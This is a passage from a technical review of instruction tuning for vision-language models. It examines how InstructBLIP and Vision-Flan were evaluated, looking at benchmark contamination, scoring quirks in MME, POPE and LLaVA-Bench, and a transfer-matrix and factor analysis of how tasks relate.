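The 2.6-point drop on VSR may be noise. Dai and colleagues used a smaller version of the dataset, and its test set as published by Liu, Emerson and Collier has 616 statements, so the drop amounts to 16 statements. Details of the evaluation can change the score by even more. *On the Performance of Multimodal Language Models* (2023) reports a rerun with InstructBLIP's published weights, apparently of the Vicuna-7B version. The NoCaps and ScienceQA scores were within about a point of the originals, but the VSR score was 58.5% instead of 54.3%. That difference is about as large as the gain from tuning, which had raised this version's score from 50.0% to 54.3%.

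### Instructions compared with plain multitask training

Tuning on many tasks might improve a model even without instructions. To isolate the effect of instructions, Dai and colleagues trained BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XL on the same datasets and with the same settings, but in two other formats. One format used each dataset's plain inputs and outputs. The other put a label such as "[Visual question answering:VQAv2]" before the input.

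At test time, they gave instructions to the model trained on plain inputs, except in captioning, where it did better with the image alone. They tested the model trained with labels on instructions and labels separately. For held-out datasets, the label contained only the task name, because the dataset's name had not appeared in training.

All these models performed about equally well on the validation or test splits of the training datasets, but only instruction tuning helped on eight held-out datasets. In the main results table, BLIP-2 averages 46.4 on those eight and InstructBLIP 52.8. Dai and colleagues found that models trained with either kind of multitask training scored about the same as BLIP-2. This agrees with FLAN's result, though an average over eight datasets could hide exceptions like the two classification tasks in MultiInstruct where task names worked better.

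The experiment shows that the format of the training data matters greatly, but it is less clear that the model learned to follow instructions in general. In question answering, the plain input already contains the question, which is itself a request. The model trained on plain inputs has not seen the words around the question, such as "Short answer:", before the test, so some of the gap may come from an unfamiliar prompt. Testing the other model with labels avoids part of this problem, but for a withheld category the task name is also new. Three of the eight datasets (TextVQA, ScienceQA and VizWiz) belong to tasks seen in training, so the average mixes the two kinds of held-out test.

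### How unseen were the four withheld categories?

Most of the withheld tasks can be posed as questions with short answers, a format InstructBLIP was trained on extensively. The clearest example is GQA, which is categorised as visual reasoning but consists of questions about photographs, such as "What animal is in the box?" *GQA* (2019) generated its questions from 524 patterns, 274 of them derived from the original VQA dataset. It also reports that a model trained only on VQA scored 39.8% on GQA, while the same type of model scored 54.1% when trained on GQA itself. Much of the skill therefore carried over from ordinary question answering years before instruction tuning, and FLAN's rule of withholding related tasks together would probably have put GQA and VQAv2 in one group.

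Dai and colleagues tested GQA and all three video datasets with the prompt "Question: … Short answer:", which is also one of their training templates, word for word. With FlanT5-XL, these four datasets gained between 10% and 54%, while the other four unseen-task datasets gained between 2% and 10%. But three of the first four are video datasets, so the larger gains could be due to the prompt, the task or both.

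For video, Dai and colleagues took four evenly spaced frames from each clip. The image encoder and Q-Former processed each frame separately, and the language model received the four sets of features in a row. The multi-image input was new, but a single frame is often enough to answer some questions, such as what someone is holding. Other questions, such as what a person did after sitting down, depend on the order of events. Shuffling the frames, or showing only one, would show how much the scores depend on that order. Without such a test, the 54% gain on MSRVTT-QA is good evidence that question answering transfers to video frames, but weak evidence that the model understands change over time.

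Dialogue was not entirely new to InstructBLIP either, because its training data include LLaVA's 58,000 conversations about images. Yet its score improved the least on Visual Dialog. The evaluator only ranks 100 candidate replies by the probability the model gives each, so the model doesn't have to converse. InstructBLIP's reciprocal rank of 0.466 is better than the 0.37 from always preferring common answers. *Visual Coreference Resolution in Visual Dialog using Neural Module Networks* (2018) lists 0.554 for a simple model trained on Visual Dialog, though on a different set of test images.

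The measure may also miss improvements, since it rewards only the reply that one person gave. *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (2019) argues that this reply can reflect personal habits, such as a preference for longer answers. In *Efficient Attention Mechanism for Visual Dialog that can Handle All the Interactions* (2019), a model had a high reciprocal rank after five passes through the training data but ranked the other acceptable replies poorly. Continuing to 12 passes greatly improved its score for ranking all relevant replies. InstructBLIP's replies may therefore have improved even though its reciprocal rank barely changed.

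The image classification category contains only HatefulMemes. The prompt includes the meme's text and the question "Is it hateful?", so this is also a yes/no question. HatefulMemes is an unusual choice to represent classification, because judging a meme requires knowledge of language and society as well as recognising objects.

Xu, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *LVLM-eHub*, a comparison of eight vision-language models, ran more ordinary classification tests. InstructBLIP beat BLIP-2 on all four datasets:

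| Dataset | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet1K | 23.7% | 24.5% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR10 | 58.2% | 67.2% | 99.7% |
| Pets37 | 34.8% | 38.9% | 96.7% |
| Flowers102 | 19.4% | 21.8% | 99.6% |

The gains are mostly small, and some may come from the change in language model from FlanT5-XL to Vicuna-7B rather than from tuning.

IconQA and VSR are better candidates for new tasks. IconQA uses abstract diagrams that look quite different from the photographs in most of the training data, although the model had practised multiple choice on A-OKVQA. In VSR, the model judges a statement instead of answering a question. Scores on both rose by less than 10% with FlanT5-XL. A later study by some of the same researchers directly measured how much training on one task helps with another.

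### Where the test images came from

Much of InstructBLIP's training data, including COCO Caption, VQAv2, OK-VQA, A-OKVQA and LLaVA's instructions, uses images from COCO. The model also starts from BLIP-2, which had been pretrained on 129 million images. Li and colleagues list the sources as COCO, Visual Genome, three collections of captioned web images and 115 million images from LAION, another web collection.

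Web CapFilt may also have added Visual Genome images to the tuning data. Dai and colleagues describe it as 14 million image-text pairs from the web, also used to train BLIP and BLIP-2. *BLIP* (2022) describes a pool of 14 million images that includes COCO and Visual Genome as well as the web collections. Web CapFilt may be this whole pool, even though its name suggests only web images.

Among the 13 test datasets, GQA, Visual Dialog and VSR have ties to COCO or Visual Genome:

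- **GQA** uses Visual Genome's photographs for training and validation. On the dataset's website, Stanford warns that image features trained on Visual Genome can give "false" scores on the validation part, but calls them completely safe for the part named test-dev. Dai and colleagues used test-dev. This was an important choice, because leaving Visual Genome out of training would not have been enough to make the validation part clean. *X-LXMERT* (2020) gives a count of 51,000 photographs that Visual Genome shares with COCO, nearly half of Visual Genome.
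- **Visual Dialog** uses COCO photographs for training, but Dai and colleagues tested on its validation part. The 2,064 images there come from Flickr, as *Reasoning Visual Dialog with Sparse Graph Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2020) explains.
- **VSR** draws on COCO's training and validation photographs, and InstructBLIP's captioning data alone cover about 82,000 of those 123,287 images. If VSR's creators drew evenly from the whole collection, about two thirds of its test photographs also appeared in InstructBLIP's training data, with captions and often with questions.

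Dai and colleagues used the "zero-shot" version of VSR, in which Liu, Emerson and Collier kept the objects in the training and test parts separate, so that dogs, for example, appear in only one. This makes the test harder for a model trained on VSR, but has little effect for InstructBLIP, which wasn't trained on VSR and whose training data already included the same kinds of object in COCO's captions and questions.

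Dai and colleagues state that they chose the datasets so that "no evaluation data appear in the held-in training cluster". This is plausible if evaluation data means complete test items, each with its image, question and answer. It is almost certainly false for VSR if evaluation data includes images on their own. The statement covers only the instruction-tuning data, not the data used to pretrain BLIP-2, its image encoder or its language model. Dai and colleagues also describe choosing between datasets, not searching for matching images, so the same Flickr photograph could still appear in both COCO and Flickr30K, for example.

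Image overlap in pretraining can't by itself explain why InstructBLIP beats BLIP-2, because both had the same pretraining. Overlap in the tuning data could have given InstructBLIP an advantage, but there is little evidence that it did. VSR has the most obvious overlap, yet InstructBLIP's gains over BLIP-2 on it were small, and with FlanT5-XXL InstructBLIP scored lower.

### How the checkpoint was chosen

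A model's scores change during training, so researchers must choose which saved copy, or checkpoint, to test. Dai and colleagues trained for up to 60,000 steps and checked performance every 3,000, which gives up to 20 checkpoints per model. They picked a single "optimal" one for all the datasets but don't name the data they used to pick it.

If Dai and colleagues chose the checkpoint using the validation parts of the training datasets, the held-out tests remain clean. If held-out scores influenced the choice, the test data played a small part in producing the model. The choice can matter, because they found that without balanced sampling, performance on different datasets peaked at very different steps. Using one checkpoint for all datasets limits the possible advantage, since they could not pick the best step for each. A gain of 12.7 points on iVQA is unlikely to come from this choice, but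 a gain of 0.3 or 0.9 on Visual Dialog could.

### Two opposite verdicts

Xu and colleagues (not the group behind MultiInstruct) disagreed about how well InstructBLIP generalises. They concluded that it "heavily overfits many existing tasks" and does poorly in open-ended use. Part of their evidence came from an online arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better reply. InstructBLIP came sixth of eight, with a rating of 1,004 against 1,027 for the leader, mPLUG-Owl.

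Under the usual Elo formula, however, a 23-point gap means the leader would beat InstructBLIP only about 53% of the time. InstructBLIP would beat BLIP-2, which came last, about 58% of the time. Voters may also prefer fuller replies, which would count against a model trained largely on short answers. The arena results therefore give little support to the claim of heavy overfitting.

*On the Performance of Multimodal Language Models* reaches the opposite conclusion, that InstructBLIP is the only model it compares that keeps performing well outside its training distribution, because its data is more varied. It bases this on scores on NoCaps, ScienceQA and VSR. InstructBLIP had trained on the categories that NoCaps and ScienceQA belong to, so those scores show only that it can handle new datasets. VSR was the only withheld task of the three, and InstructBLIP scored 58.5% on it, barely ahead of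 the 57.2% for MiniGPT-4, which was tuned on just 3,500 image descriptions.

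## Vision-Flan: does training on more tasks help on other benchmarks?

If varied training data make a model generalise, then adding tasks should raise its scores even when the total number of examples stays the same. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Vision-Flan* with 187 tasks and 1,664,261 examples from academic datasets. The group included the three researchers who built MultiInstruct, which had a third as many tasks. This time they tested on benchmarks that other researchers had built, rather than withholding some of their own tasks.

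### Building the suite

Two doctoral students searched for suitable datasets, and seven graduate students processed them and wrote one instruction per task. The group also derived new tasks by merging or simplifying existing annotations. For example, they turned COCO's object labels into a selection task, in which the model picks the object in the picture from a list. The wrong options are objects that occur only in other pictures.

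The group solved 20 items of each new task by hand and accepted the task only if their answers matched the intended ones. One of two doctoral students reviewed each instruction until it was clear. The two students then kept the tasks that had fluent instructions and did not overlap with others. The group sampled up to 10,000 examples from each of these tasks.

The check for overlap can't have been strict. Seven of the tasks ask whether a picture is a photograph, painting, cartoon or sketch, and differ only in whether it shows a dog, an elephant, a giraffe, a guitar, a horse, a house or a person. Four dialogue tasks use the dataset of Das and colleagues and differ in the length of the conversation so far. Just over 100 tasks are classification in a broad sense, and about 40 of those mainly ask what object a picture shows. The total number of tasks is 196 in a comparison table in the paper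 but 191 in the public release on the *Vision-Flan* website.

Testing on outside benchmarks makes it easy to compare models, but the benchmarks may include datasets the models were trained on. Seven of InstructBLIP's 13 test datasets, including GQA, IconQA and Visual Dialog, are training data in Vision-Flan. In one case study, Xu and colleagues showed that their models name people and places better than a rival model does, but the images came from WIT, a Wikipedia collection that is also one of their training datasets.

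The main benchmarks were:

- **MMBench:** multiple-choice questions covering 20 abilities.
- **MME:** yes/no questions in 14 subtasks.
- **MMMU:** questions that require college-level knowledge.
- **POPE:** yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture.
- **MM-Vet:** open questions that combine several skills.
- **LLaVA-Bench:** open-ended requests, with GPT-4 grading the replies.

### The same number of examples, spread over more tasks

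The starting model has LLaVA's design, with a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna as its language model, and had learned only to caption images. Xu and colleagues first showed that its scores rose as they added tasks, but each added task also brought more examples, as in MultiInstruct. They then fixed the total at about 100,000 or 200,000 examples and varied only the number of tasks. The table also shows the untuned model and the one trained on the full suite.

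| Training data | MMBench | MME | POPE | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 45.0 | 936.3 | 51.9 | not given |
| 10 tasks × 10,000 | 58.3 | 723.9 | 81.0 | 32.6 |
| 187 tasks × 500 | 58.8 | 1314.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 |
| 20 tasks × 10,000 | 58.8 | 897.3 | 83.4 | 31.8 |
| 187 tasks × 1,000 | 63.5 | 1373.5 | 83.6 | 33.7 |
| Full suite | 69.8 | 1537.8 | 85.9 | 34.4 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that training on more tasks significantly improves performance. The gain on MME is large, although the 187-task models were trained on slightly fewer examples (93,500 at the smaller budget and 187,000 at the larger) than the models they were compared with. But the gain on MMBench is half a point at the smaller budget, and the gains on POPE and MMMU are at most 2.3 points.

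MME's scoring explains part of the contrast. The table gives scores for MME's ten perception subtasks, each worth up to 200 points. Every image has two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". A subtask's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. Random guessing would get about 50 + 25 points per subtask, or 750 in total, and always answering "yes" would get 500.

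The ten-task model scored 723.9 on MME, which is no better than guessing and worse than before tuning. It may have favoured one answer, or given replies other than "yes" or "no", which MME's scoring program would not count because it checks for an exact word. The model could evidently answer some yes/no questions, because it scored 81.0 on POPE, which uses the same kind of scoring. MMBench uses GPT-4 to judge whether replies are correct, so an unusual form of answer lowers the score less there.

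The other likely reason is that Vision-Flan covers most of what MME tests. Its training tasks match eight of MME's ten perception subtasks: existence, number, position, colour, celebrities, scenes, artworks and reading text. The other two are posters and landmarks. Training on all 187 tasks covers all eight, whereas training on ten tasks probably covers only a few. On this reading, the jump on MME shows the benefit of training on relevant tasks, not generalisation to unfamiliar ones.

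The MMBench results are harder to explain this way. Increasing the data from 100,000 to 200,000 examples raised the score by 0.5 points when the number of tasks rose from 10 to 20, but by 4.7 points when both sets drew on all 187 tasks. Variety may therefore make additional data more useful. But Xu and colleagues report only one run per setting and don't name the 10 or 20 tasks. Repeating the experiment with several random selections of ten tasks would show how much the choice of tasks matters.

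Each task comes with its own instruction, so a model trained on 187 tasks sees 187 instructions instead of the ten it would see with ten tasks. Many of these specify the form of the answer, such as one or two words. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, isolated the effect of such format instructions by tuning models on 5,000 examples that either did or did not include them. They then gave the models text classification tasks with altered labels, for example telling them to call a favourable film review "negative". The models trained with format instructions generally followed these requests more accurately. Some of the benefit of training on more tasks could therefore come from practice at following instructions.

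Tuning can improve scores on image benchmarks even without using any images. In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024) tuned models of LLaVA's design on 80,000 examples. With text-only examples, the version based on the language model Llama 2 rose from an average of 36.7 to 49.5 on four image benchmarks it had not trained on. With LLaVA's mostly visual mix it reached 54.9, so text alone produced about 70% of the gain. On AI2D, a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams, the text-only model went from 24.8, about the level of guessing among four options, to 52.7. Evidently, a large part of a model's score on these benchmarks depends on answering questions in the expected way, which it can learn from any sufficiently varied set of questions.

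### One thousand conversations

Most of Vision-Flan's answers are short, and Vision-Flan Base, the model trained on it, gives short replies. Xu and colleagues then tuned this model on 1,000 of the items that GPT-4 had written for LLaVA, producing Vision-Flan Chat. The table compares both models with LLaVA-1.5, an improved version of LLaVA. LLaVA-1.5 has the same encoder and language model as the Vision-Flan models, but its training mix included only eight academic datasets.

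| Benchmark | Vision-Flan Base | Vision-Flan Chat | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 38.5 | 78.3 | 70.7 |
| MM-Vet | 33.4 | 38.0 | 35.4 |
| MMBench | 69.8 | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| MME | 1537.8 | 1490.6 | 1531.3 |
| MMMU | 34.4 | 34.3 | 33.6 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| Four classification datasets (average) | 87.2 | 84.0 | 73.3 |

The 1,000 conversations doubled the score on LLaVA-Bench, while most other scores changed little. The model can't have learned much about pictures from so few examples, even though the published settings (128 steps of 64 examples) imply about eight passes over them. When Xu and colleagues used more than 1,000 conversations, up to 158,000, the LLaVA-Bench score fell.

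The conversations had the most effect when the model trained on them last, as one would expect if they mainly set the style of its replies. Mixing 1,000 of them into the Vision-Flan data and training on everything at once gave a LLaVA-Bench score of only 52.7, and mixing in all 158,000 gave 63.9.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the language model in Vision-Flan Base with an off-the-shelf Llama 2 Chat, which had never been trained to read this model's image features. MMBench fell from 69.8 to 47.2, POPE from 85.9 to 66.1, and MME from 1537.8 to 852.6, which is not far above guessing. But the LLaVA-Bench score rose from 38.5 to 69.9, almost level with LLaVA-1.5. They suggest that LLaVA-Bench depends more on what the language model already knows than on how well it understands the image, and that GPT-4, which grades the replies, prefers long ones like its own.

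This makes LLaVA-Bench a poor measure of whether a model can discuss a picture accurately. A model can score well despite weak vision, and may score poorly only because its replies are brief. Vision-Flan Base trained on five dialogue tasks but scored just six points above the untuned model's 32.4. Those tasks taught it to answer each question in a conversation briefly, while LLaVA-Bench rewards full and helpful replies. Researchers call both abilities dialogue, but a model can be good at only one of them.

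### Does the model forget how to classify?

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability when a model trains on something new. Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested for it by comparing vision-language models with their vision encoders. CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA, learned to match images with text, so it can classify a picture by itself by picking the label that fits best. A vision-language model built on CLIP should ideally classify pictures as well as CLIP does.

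Zhai and colleagues tested models on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes) and miniImageNet (100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs). They listed all the labels in the prompt, asked for one, and used GPT-3.5 to check whether the reply matched the correct label. CLIP averaged 81.9% on the four datasets, while LLaVA-13B averaged 49.1%. InstructBLIP-13B averaged 39.7%, while its own encoder averaged 79.0%.

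Forgetting is a questionable name for this gap. LLaVA's encoder stays frozen during training, so it can't forget anything. The language model has to learn to put the encoder's information into words, and Zhai and colleagues point out that the models had not trained on these four datasets. The form of the replies also affected the scores; for example, InstructBLIP called an aquarium fish "a picture of a fish in a tank" instead of giving the label. When Zhai and colleagues replaced the GPT-3.5 judge with a rule that picks the label closest in meaning to the reply, LLaVA-7B's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 28.4% on miniImageNet but fell from 57.0% to 46.1% on MNIST.

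Xu and colleagues ran the test with Vicuna as the judge and reported an average of 87.2% for Vision-Flan Base and 73.3% for LLaVA-1.5. They took this as evidence that their data reduce forgetting. But Vision-Flan Base probably learned some of this classification during tuning, because it scored higher than CLIP itself (81.9%), and a model that had only preserved its encoder's ability would not be expected to do that. The comparison with CLIP is rough, since Vision-Flan uses a higher-resolution version of it.

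None of the four test datasets appears by name in Vision-Flan's list of training data, but the list includes datasets closely related to three of them.

| Test dataset | Closest training datasets | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, STL-10 | CINIC-10 has the same ten classes and contains every CIFAR-10 image; STL-10 has nine of the ten classes |
| MNIST | MNIST-M | handwritten digits from MNIST, placed on photographic backgrounds |
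| miniImageNet | Stanford Dogs, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch | photographs from ImageNet, or new pictures of its classes |
| CIFAR-100 | general object recognition sets | some of the same kinds of object |

CINIC-10 is the most direct case. *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018) describes how the dataset combines all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size. The images are split equally into training, validation and test sets. The test set includes all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The training and validation sets each include 20,000 of the remaining CIFAR-10 training images.

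Vision-Flan has five tasks based on CINIC-10. Three ask the model to name the animal or vehicle, and two ask only whether the picture shows an animal or something that can carry goods. Xu and colleagues don't state which part of CINIC-10 they trained on, or which part of CIFAR-10 they tested on. The number of shared images depends on both. If each task took 10,000 images at random, the expected numbers per task would be:

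| Part of CINIC-10 in training | CIFAR-10 test images | CIFAR-10 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Training or validation part | 0 | about 2,200 |
| Test part | about 1,100 | about 1,100 |
| All three parts | about 370 | about 1,850 |

If Xu and colleagues followed the usual split, tuning on CINIC-10's training set and scoring on CIFAR-10's test set, no image occurs in both. But Zhai and colleagues had tested their tuned models on a random fifth of the datasets' training images. If Xu and colleagues did the same, some CIFAR-10 images would almost certainly be in both the training and test data, in many cases with their labels. Even with no shared images, CIFAR-10 is close to a held-in dataset, because the model was trained to name the same ten classes in images of the same size.

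The overlap with miniImageNet is less obvious. Its classes include dog breeds such as the Saluki, the Tibetan mastiff and the Gordon setter. The model learns to name those breeds from Stanford Dogs, whose photographs also come from ImageNet, so some pictures may appear in both datasets with the same label. CINIC-10's ImageNet photographs could overlap with miniImageNet too, though they are much smaller and have only a general label such as "dog".

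Training a model to classify some classes of image doesn't automatically help it with others. When Zhai and colleagues tuned only LLaVA-13B's adapter on miniImageNet for three passes, accuracy on that dataset's training images rose from 34.3% to 90.4%. When they tuned it on CIFAR-10 instead, accuracy on miniImageNet fell to 22.0%. However, a single pass over one of their three colour-image datasets did help with the other two.

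Vision-Flan Base is a better classifier than LLaVA-1.5, but the test can't show that training on a wide variety of tasks protects a model from forgetting, because Vision-Flan Base was trained on datasets closely related to most of the test data. Separate scores for each test dataset would help, especially for CIFAR-100, which is least related to the training data, but Xu and colleagues report only the average. Retraining the model without CINIC-10, STL-10, MNIST-M and the datasets related to ImageNet would test this more directly.

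### Training on object presence and testing on POPE

POPE has a similar problem. It measures how often a model reports things that aren't there, using questions about whether a certain object is in a COCO photograph. Vision-Flan contains a task called object presence, made from the VQA questions of Agrawal and colleagues, which are also about COCO photographs. The sample question, "Are there any animals in the photo?", has almost the same form as a POPE question.

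The six COCO object-selection tasks also resemble POPE. They cover animals, vehicles, furniture, appliances, kitchen objects and sports equipment. The prompt lists statements such as "This image contains an oven", and the model picks the true one. The wrong options name objects absent from the picture, so these tasks train the model to distinguish present objects from absent ones, as POPE requires. By InstructBLIP's definitions, POPE is at most a held-out dataset for a familiar task.

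POPE's photographs may be new to a model trained on Vision-Flan. They come from COCO's 2014 validation set, while a sample record in Hugging Face's preview of the public Vision-Flan release has a filename from the 2014 training set. But more than a dozen Vision-Flan tasks use COCO, and one record isn't enough to show that none of them include validation images.

A model doesn't need 187 tasks to do well on POPE. Vision-Flan Base scored 85.9, but BLIP-2 scored 85.3 without instruction tuning. The ten-task model reached 81.0, and tuning only the adapter on the full suite gave 83.3. Tu and colleagues also saw scores rise early. They scored POPE with F1, which combines precision and recall. Their untuned Llama 2 model got 66.7, the score a model gets by always answering "yes" when half the correct answers are "yes". Text-only tuning raised it to only 69.6, but replacing about a tenth of the text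 examples with image examples raised it to 82.8.

The bias towards "yes" can return in the second stage. When Xu and colleagues used more GPT-4-written conversations, their model said "yes" more often, even about objects that were not in the picture. That is a good reason to stop at 1,000 conversations, and it also means that a POPE score depends partly on how readily a model says "yes".

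## Do the tasks in a suite really differ? A transfer experiment

Vision-Flan has 187 tasks, but seven of them use the same question with pictures of different things. The number of tasks, and the choice of which to withhold, depend on how researchers divide them. Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, tried to base those divisions on data. They tuned models on one task at a time and measured how scores on many other tasks changed.

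### The transfer matrix

The group, which included several of InstructBLIP's creators, used four models from 2023: BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl. They avoided InstructBLIP and similar models because these had already been trained on many of the datasets. They tuned a separate copy of each model on each of 23 source tasks and scored every copy on 29 target tasks. Including the untuned models, this gave 4 × 24 × 29 = 2,784 scores. A table of such scores, with source tasks as rows and target tasks as columns, is called a transfer matrix.

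Eight question-answering datasets appear twice among the targets. In the free-answer version, the model's text must exactly match one of the human answers. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks one of five options. One or two of them are correct, so guessing scores between 20% and 40%.

The targets use different measures, including accuracy, CIDEr and ROUGE-L, so Tiong and colleagues put each score on a common scale:

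normalised score = (score after tuning on the source − untuned score) / (best score from any source − untuned score)

(The printed formula takes the maximum over target tasks, but the text and the tables fit only a maximum over source tasks.)

Suppose an untuned model scores 40% on a counting test, and the best source task raises this to 60%. A source that raises the score from 40% to 55% gets (55 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.75, which is positive transfer. A source that lowers it to 30% gets (30 − 40)/(60 − 40) = −0.5, which is negative transfer.

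The normalised score has a maximum of 1 but no fixed lower limit. BLIP-2 scored 14.4 on explaining sarcastic captions, and no source raised that above 14.9. Tuning on OCR-VQA, a set of questions about book covers, lowered it to 1.4. This 13-point loss becomes a normalised score of about −24 because the best gain was only half a point. A few targets that no source improved much can therefore dominate an average of normalised scores.

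The matrix can test the categories that other researchers chose by intuition. Dai and colleagues classed GQA as visual reasoning, a category InstructBLIP had not been trained on. But on GQA's free-answer version, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl improved 79% to 89% as much after tuning on VQAv2, an ordinary question-answering set, as they did after tuning on GQA's own training data. BLIP-2 improved 35% as much.

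VQAv2 was also one of the two most useful sources overall. The other was the multiple-choice version of A-OKVQA, which has 17,000 training examples compared with VQAv2's 444,000. LLaVA's long image descriptions were the least useful.

### Answer length

Tiong and colleagues sorted the tasks by the average length of their answers. The table gives the mean normalised score for each combination, leaving out cases where the source and target came from the same dataset.

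| Answers in the source task | Targets with 1–3 words | Targets with 6–12 words | Targets with over 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 words | −0.03 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| 6–12 words | −0.49 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Over 40 words | −0.90 | −0.87 | −0.26 |

In every column, the source tasks whose answers were similar in length to the target task's did best. All the averages are negative, so tuning on a single task usually made a model worse at the others, though the scale exaggerates losses.

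Tiong and colleagues add that the best sources almost always have answers about as long as the target's. This is true of all five of the best sources for targets with short answers, but of only three of the five for medium-length answers and two of the five for long ones. The multiple-choice version of A-OKVQA, which has one-word answers, is among the five best sources even for targets whose answers are over 40 words long.

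The two versions of each question set show that a model's answer format can hide an ability it still has. After tuning on LLaVA's conversations, BLIP-2's score on VQAv2 fell from 63.0% to 6.9% when it had to write the answer, but only from 64.7% to 57.1% when it chose among options. The model had evidently kept most of what it needed to answer the questions, but had stopped answering in one or two words.

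The same effect can be mistaken for generalisation. Untuned mPLUG-Owl scored 0.0% on all eight free-answer question sets. Tuning it to classify memes as hateful or harmless raised its free-answer score to 31.3% on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. But when it was given answer options, its score rose only from 48.0% to 52.9%. Most of the apparent gain probably came from learning to give a short answer, which is enough to get credit on many yes/no questions.

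### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

Suppose pupils who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry and physics. One hidden variable, perhaps skill with numbers, could explain why these scores are correlated. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few hidden variables, called factors, that reproduce the correlations among many scores. The psychologist Charles Spearman developed it in 1904 to study human intelligence.

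In this experiment, the 29 target tasks take the place of the subjects, and the 92 tuned models (4 models × 23 sources) take the place of the pupils. The score of tuned model *m* on task *t* is

a(m, t) = μ(m) + w₁(m) × h₁(t) + w₂(m) × h₂(t) + … + noise

Here μ(m) is the model's average, w₁(m) is how much of the first factor the model has, and h₁(t), the task's loading, is how strongly the task depends on that factor. A loading near 1 or −1 means a strong connection, and one near 0 means almost none. When two tasks have loadings of opposite sign, tuning that helps one tends to hurt the other.

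The squares of a task's loadings add up to the share of its variation that the factors explain. For example, OLIVE, a dataset that Tiong and colleagues built to imitate the varied requests of real users, has one loading of 0.61 and five of at most 0.10, so the factors explain about 40% of its variation. The remaining 60% could come from abilities that the other tasks don't measure, or from noise.

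In a first analysis, captioning and question answering depended mostly on a single factor, which Tiong and colleagues interpret as general vision-language ability. It may instead partly reflect how much a source task harms performance, since some source tasks lowered most scores at once. Either way, captioning and question answering are poor choices for a pair of unrelated tasks.

Tiong and colleagues then used regression to remove the dominant factor and analysed what was left. Two statistical tests both indicated six further factors. The labels in the last column are interpretations, because the analysis doesn't produce names for the factors.

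| Factor | Strongest positive loadings | Strongest negative loadings | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flickr30K 0.97, COCO captions 0.93, TextCaps 0.83 | OK-VQA with options −0.43 | captioning |
| 2 | TextVQA free 0.87, ChartQA free 0.67 | VQAv2 with options −0.74, GQA with options −0.55 | free answers against options, mainly for reading text |
| 3 | VQAv2 free 0.85, GQA free 0.75 | TextVQA with options −0.49, A-OKVQA with options −0.38 | free answers against options, mainly for general questions |
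| 4 | OCR-VQA with options 0.65, ChartQA with options 0.65 | CLEVR free −0.44, RAVEN-FAIR −0.40, ScienceQA −0.39 | reading text against reasoning |
| 5 | A-OKVQA with options 0.63, explaining sarcasm 0.54 | OCR-VQA free −0.66 | outside knowledge against reading text |
| 6 | OLIVE 0.61, CLEVR free 0.59, CLEVR with options 0.55, VSR 0.50 | none above 0.3 in size | spatial reasoning |

Two of the six factors mainly separate free answers from multiple choice. The VQAv2 questions load at 0.85 on factor 3 when the model writes the answer and at −0.34 when it chooses one, although the pictures and questions are the same. Someone designing a suite could therefore count these as two very different tasks when only the answer format differs.

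Format also seems to have hidden a similarity between two target tasks that use *New Yorker* cartoons. In one, the model picks the funniest caption, and in the other, it explains the joke. The analysis found no shared humour factor. Tiong and colleagues attribute this to the difference in format, but the models were also bad at both tasks, which would make a common ability hard to detect.

Separate analyses of seven free-answer sets and the corresponding seven multiple-choice sets produced similar factors for outside knowledge, reading text, and general or spatial questions. This is better evidence that those abilities are distinct, because the answer format is the same within each group.

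The reasoning end of factor 4 is less convincing. Guessing scores 12.5% on RAVEN-FAIR, a set of abstract puzzles, and every model scored between 12.0% and 13.1% after every kind of tuning. Normalisation stretches differences of a few tenths of a point to the full scale, so RAVEN-FAIR's place beside ScienceQA could be due to chance, although Tiong and colleagues take it as a sign of the method's power.

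### Would other models give the same map?

To check whether the factors were stable, Tiong and colleagues derived them from three models and used them to reconstruct the fourth model's scores. The error was 14.2 for MiniGPT-4 and 16.3 for mPLUG-Owl, but 63.0 for LLaVA and 85.6 for BLIP-2. Leaving BLIP-2 out of the derivation cut LLaVA's error to 25.2.

They attribute this to BLIP-2's more thorough training. Its untuned average was 47.6, while the other three models scored between 22.6 and 29.5. The normalisation may add to the problem, because scores of larger magnitude leave larger errors. BLIP-2 often had little room for improvement, which produced normalised scores as low as −30, while MiniGPT-4's never fell below about −3. Either way, the factors fit the strongest of the four models worst, which is a reason to doubt that the factors describe today's much stronger models.

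The experiment also tuned models on only one source at a time, as Tiong and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a suite mixes many. A model that sees both long and short answers in training should be less likely to default to one length. Each task had only one instruction template, because several templates per task gave worse results in early trials. Using a single template may have made it easier for a model to learn a fixed style of answer.

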